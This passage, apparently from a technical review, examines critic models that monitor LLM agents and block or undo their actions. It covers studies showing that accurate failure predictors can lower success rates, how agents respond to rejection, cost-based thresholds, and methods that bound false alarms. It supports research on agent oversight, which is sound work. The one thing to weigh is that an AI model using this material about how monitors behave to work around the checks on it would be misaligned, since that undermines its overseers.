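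### Accurate critics that make agents worse

The most direct study of this question is *The Intervention Paradox* by Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), who trained a small critic to predict, from the steps so far, whether an agent's attempt would fail. On new tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means that when a step from a failed attempt was compared with one from a successful attempt, the critic gave the first a higher risk of failure 94% of the time. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or added a warning.

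On HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several documents, no version of this method improved any of the three agents. GLM-4.7 was unchanged at best, Qwen-3-8B lost at least 2.3 points, and MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to below 39% in every version. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks where all three agents usually fail, the best version for each agent gained between 0.5 and 2.8 points.

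The researchers explain the pattern by counting two kinds of change. Let *f* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without a critic, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

*f* × *r* − (1 − *f*) × *d*,

which is positive only if *f* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). A pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks gave an *r* of about 12% and a *d* of about 56%, so intervention should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. It failed 89%, and intervention did help.

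Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before deploying a critic. This is sensible because the pilot measures the effect that matters, but 50 tasks is a small sample. The percentages are consistent with three runs that had 16 successes in total, nine of which intervention turned into failures. With so few cases, the threshold could fall anywhere from about 73% to 87% by chance alone.

Even perfect detection would have helped only modestly on HotPotQA. If the system had intervened only on attempts that were going to fail, the agents would have gained 4 to 8 points, compared with 7 to 11 from running each task twice and always keeping the better result. Qwen-3-8B also scored lower with the critic than without it at other thresholds between 40% and 90%. Almost all of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when an agent that already had the right answer often dropped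 it and started an unnecessary search.

The critic in this study predicts the outcome of the whole attempt, so it may flag a good step in an attempt that will fail anyway, and undoing that step cannot help. An action critic should do less of this damage. The study's agents were also weaker than today's best. Newer agents may respond better to correction, but they also fail less often, so a critic has fewer failing attempts to rescue and more successful ones to disrupt.

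A high AUROC can also come from recognizing hard tasks. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied programs that predict whether a coding agent will fail to fix a software issue. Predictors that read the agent's steps had an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score that only counted how many other models had failed the same issue reached 0.92. Reading the steps did not measurably improve predictions that already accounted for the issue's difficulty and the model's identity.

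A retry mostly helps when a capable agent has had a bad run, so an alarm that goes off on hard tasks selects the cases where a retry is least likely to work. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes checking for this by comparing successes and failures of the same model on the same task. Predicting failure can still save money even if it doesn't raise the success rate. The same paper cites a system that uses 15% to 20% fewer tokens by stopping and restarting unpromising runs, with false alarms on 5% of successful runs.

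### What happens after a rejection

Lee and Choi studied how small agents respond to feedback. After a checker flagged that Qwen3-VL-30B was stuck in a loop, the agent repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases. After a second checker rejected its claim to have finished, it made the same claim again in 73.4% of cases. With the second checker, its success rate on OSWorld fell from 35.3% to 34.2%.

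Their own method gives the agent no verbal feedback. When the agent seems stuck in a loop, the system samples four new actions, removes those that would continue the loop, and lets the agent choose from the rest. When the agent wants to stop, the system samples four more actions and accepts the stop only if all of them agree. This raised the success rate to 38.8%, even though the method is poor at detecting whether a task is finished, with a TNR of only 26.3%. Sampling at every step lowered the success rate to 23.5%. The results support Wu and colleagues' explanation for UI-TARS, since changing what happens after a rejection helped and verbal feedback did not.

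The two critics with the most similar accuracy on OS-Critic Bench, HiViG (59.3%) and GUI-Critic-R1 (59.5%), had opposite effects on an agent's success rate. Lee and colleagues, who built HiViG, tried both with Gemini 3 Flash on web, phone and desktop tasks. The agent's average success rate was 41.4% without a critic, 36.1% with GUI-Critic-R1 and 50.4% with HiViG.

Much of HiViG's gain comes from a running summary of what the agent has achieved, which is separate from HiViG's judgments. On the web tasks, the summary alone raised the success rate from 30.0% to 42.9%, and the judgments alone raised it to 35.1%. GUI-Critic-R1 lowered it to 22.1%. So even without the summary, the two critics' judgments had opposite effects despite their equal accuracy.

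One possible reason is that GUI-Critic-R1 rejects more correct actions. If 90% of 1,000 actions were correct, it would reject about 97 of the correct ones, while HiViG would reject about 17. GUI-Critic-R1 would catch only about 10 more errors. HiViG's feedback also differs in content, so the rejection rates may not be the whole explanation.

### Setting the threshold by cost

How strict a critic should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that a needless block costs *B*, a missed error costs *M*, and a justified block costs nothing. If the chance that an action is wrong is *q*, approving it costs *q* × *M* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *q*) × *B*. Blocking is cheaper when

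*q* > *B*/(*B* + *M*).

For example, if a needless block wastes 10 seconds and a typical missed error takes a minute to undo, the critic should block any action with more than a 10/70, or 14%, chance of being wrong. If the action would delete a file that takes an hour to replace, the threshold drops to 0.3%. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to suit all actions.

The chance *q* must be accurate for the agent in use. If a critic's probabilities are accurate on a balanced test, the odds it gives for an error must be multiplied by (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the share of the agent's actions that are correct. When *p* is 90%, a 60% chance of error on the balanced test becomes 14% in use. If 14% is the right threshold for blocking an action in use, the matching threshold on the critic's original scale is 60%, and the usual 50% would block too many actions.

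For critics that only answer yes or no, the time lost to each kind of error also determines which critic to use. This table covers 1,000 actions, 900 of them correct, where each needless block loses 10 seconds and each missed error loses a minute. The last column shows the results if 60% of justified blocks achieve nothing because the agent repeats its mistake, roughly as in the loops that Lee and Choi observed.

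| Critic | Needless blocks | Missed errors | Total cost | Total cost if 60% of justified blocks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| HiViG | 17 | 80 | 83 minutes | 95 minutes |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 129 | 50 | 71 minutes | 101 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 293 | 31 | 80 minutes | 121 minutes |

If the agent corrects every mistake that the critic catches, OS-Oracle-7B is the best choice. GPT-5 would be better if a missed error did more than about nine times as much harm as a needless block, and HiViG would be better if it did less than about four times as much. If the agent mostly repeats its mistakes, only HiViG is still better than no critic, and GPT-5 is the worst option even though it was the most accurate of the three on the balanced test.

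Developers often can't quantify these harms, but they can limit how often the critic disturbs an attempt that would have succeeded. A limit per action is not enough, because false alarms add up over a long task. If the verdicts are independent, an attempt with 15 correct actions avoids any rejection about 75% of the time with HiViG, 10% with OS-Oracle-7B and 0.3% with GPT-5.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies its limit on false alarms to the whole attempt. In its simplest form, the method takes a set of successful attempts, records the highest alarm score in each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share, say 5%, would have triggered an alarm. It adds a safety margin because the sample is small. To be 95% sure of keeping to a 5% limit, the developer needs at least 59 successful attempts.

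This procedure needs no failed attempts, and its guarantee does not depend on the base rate or the mix of cases. But it doesn't guarantee that the critic catches many failures. A developer who worries more about missed failures can limit those instead, but then needs a set of failed attempts.
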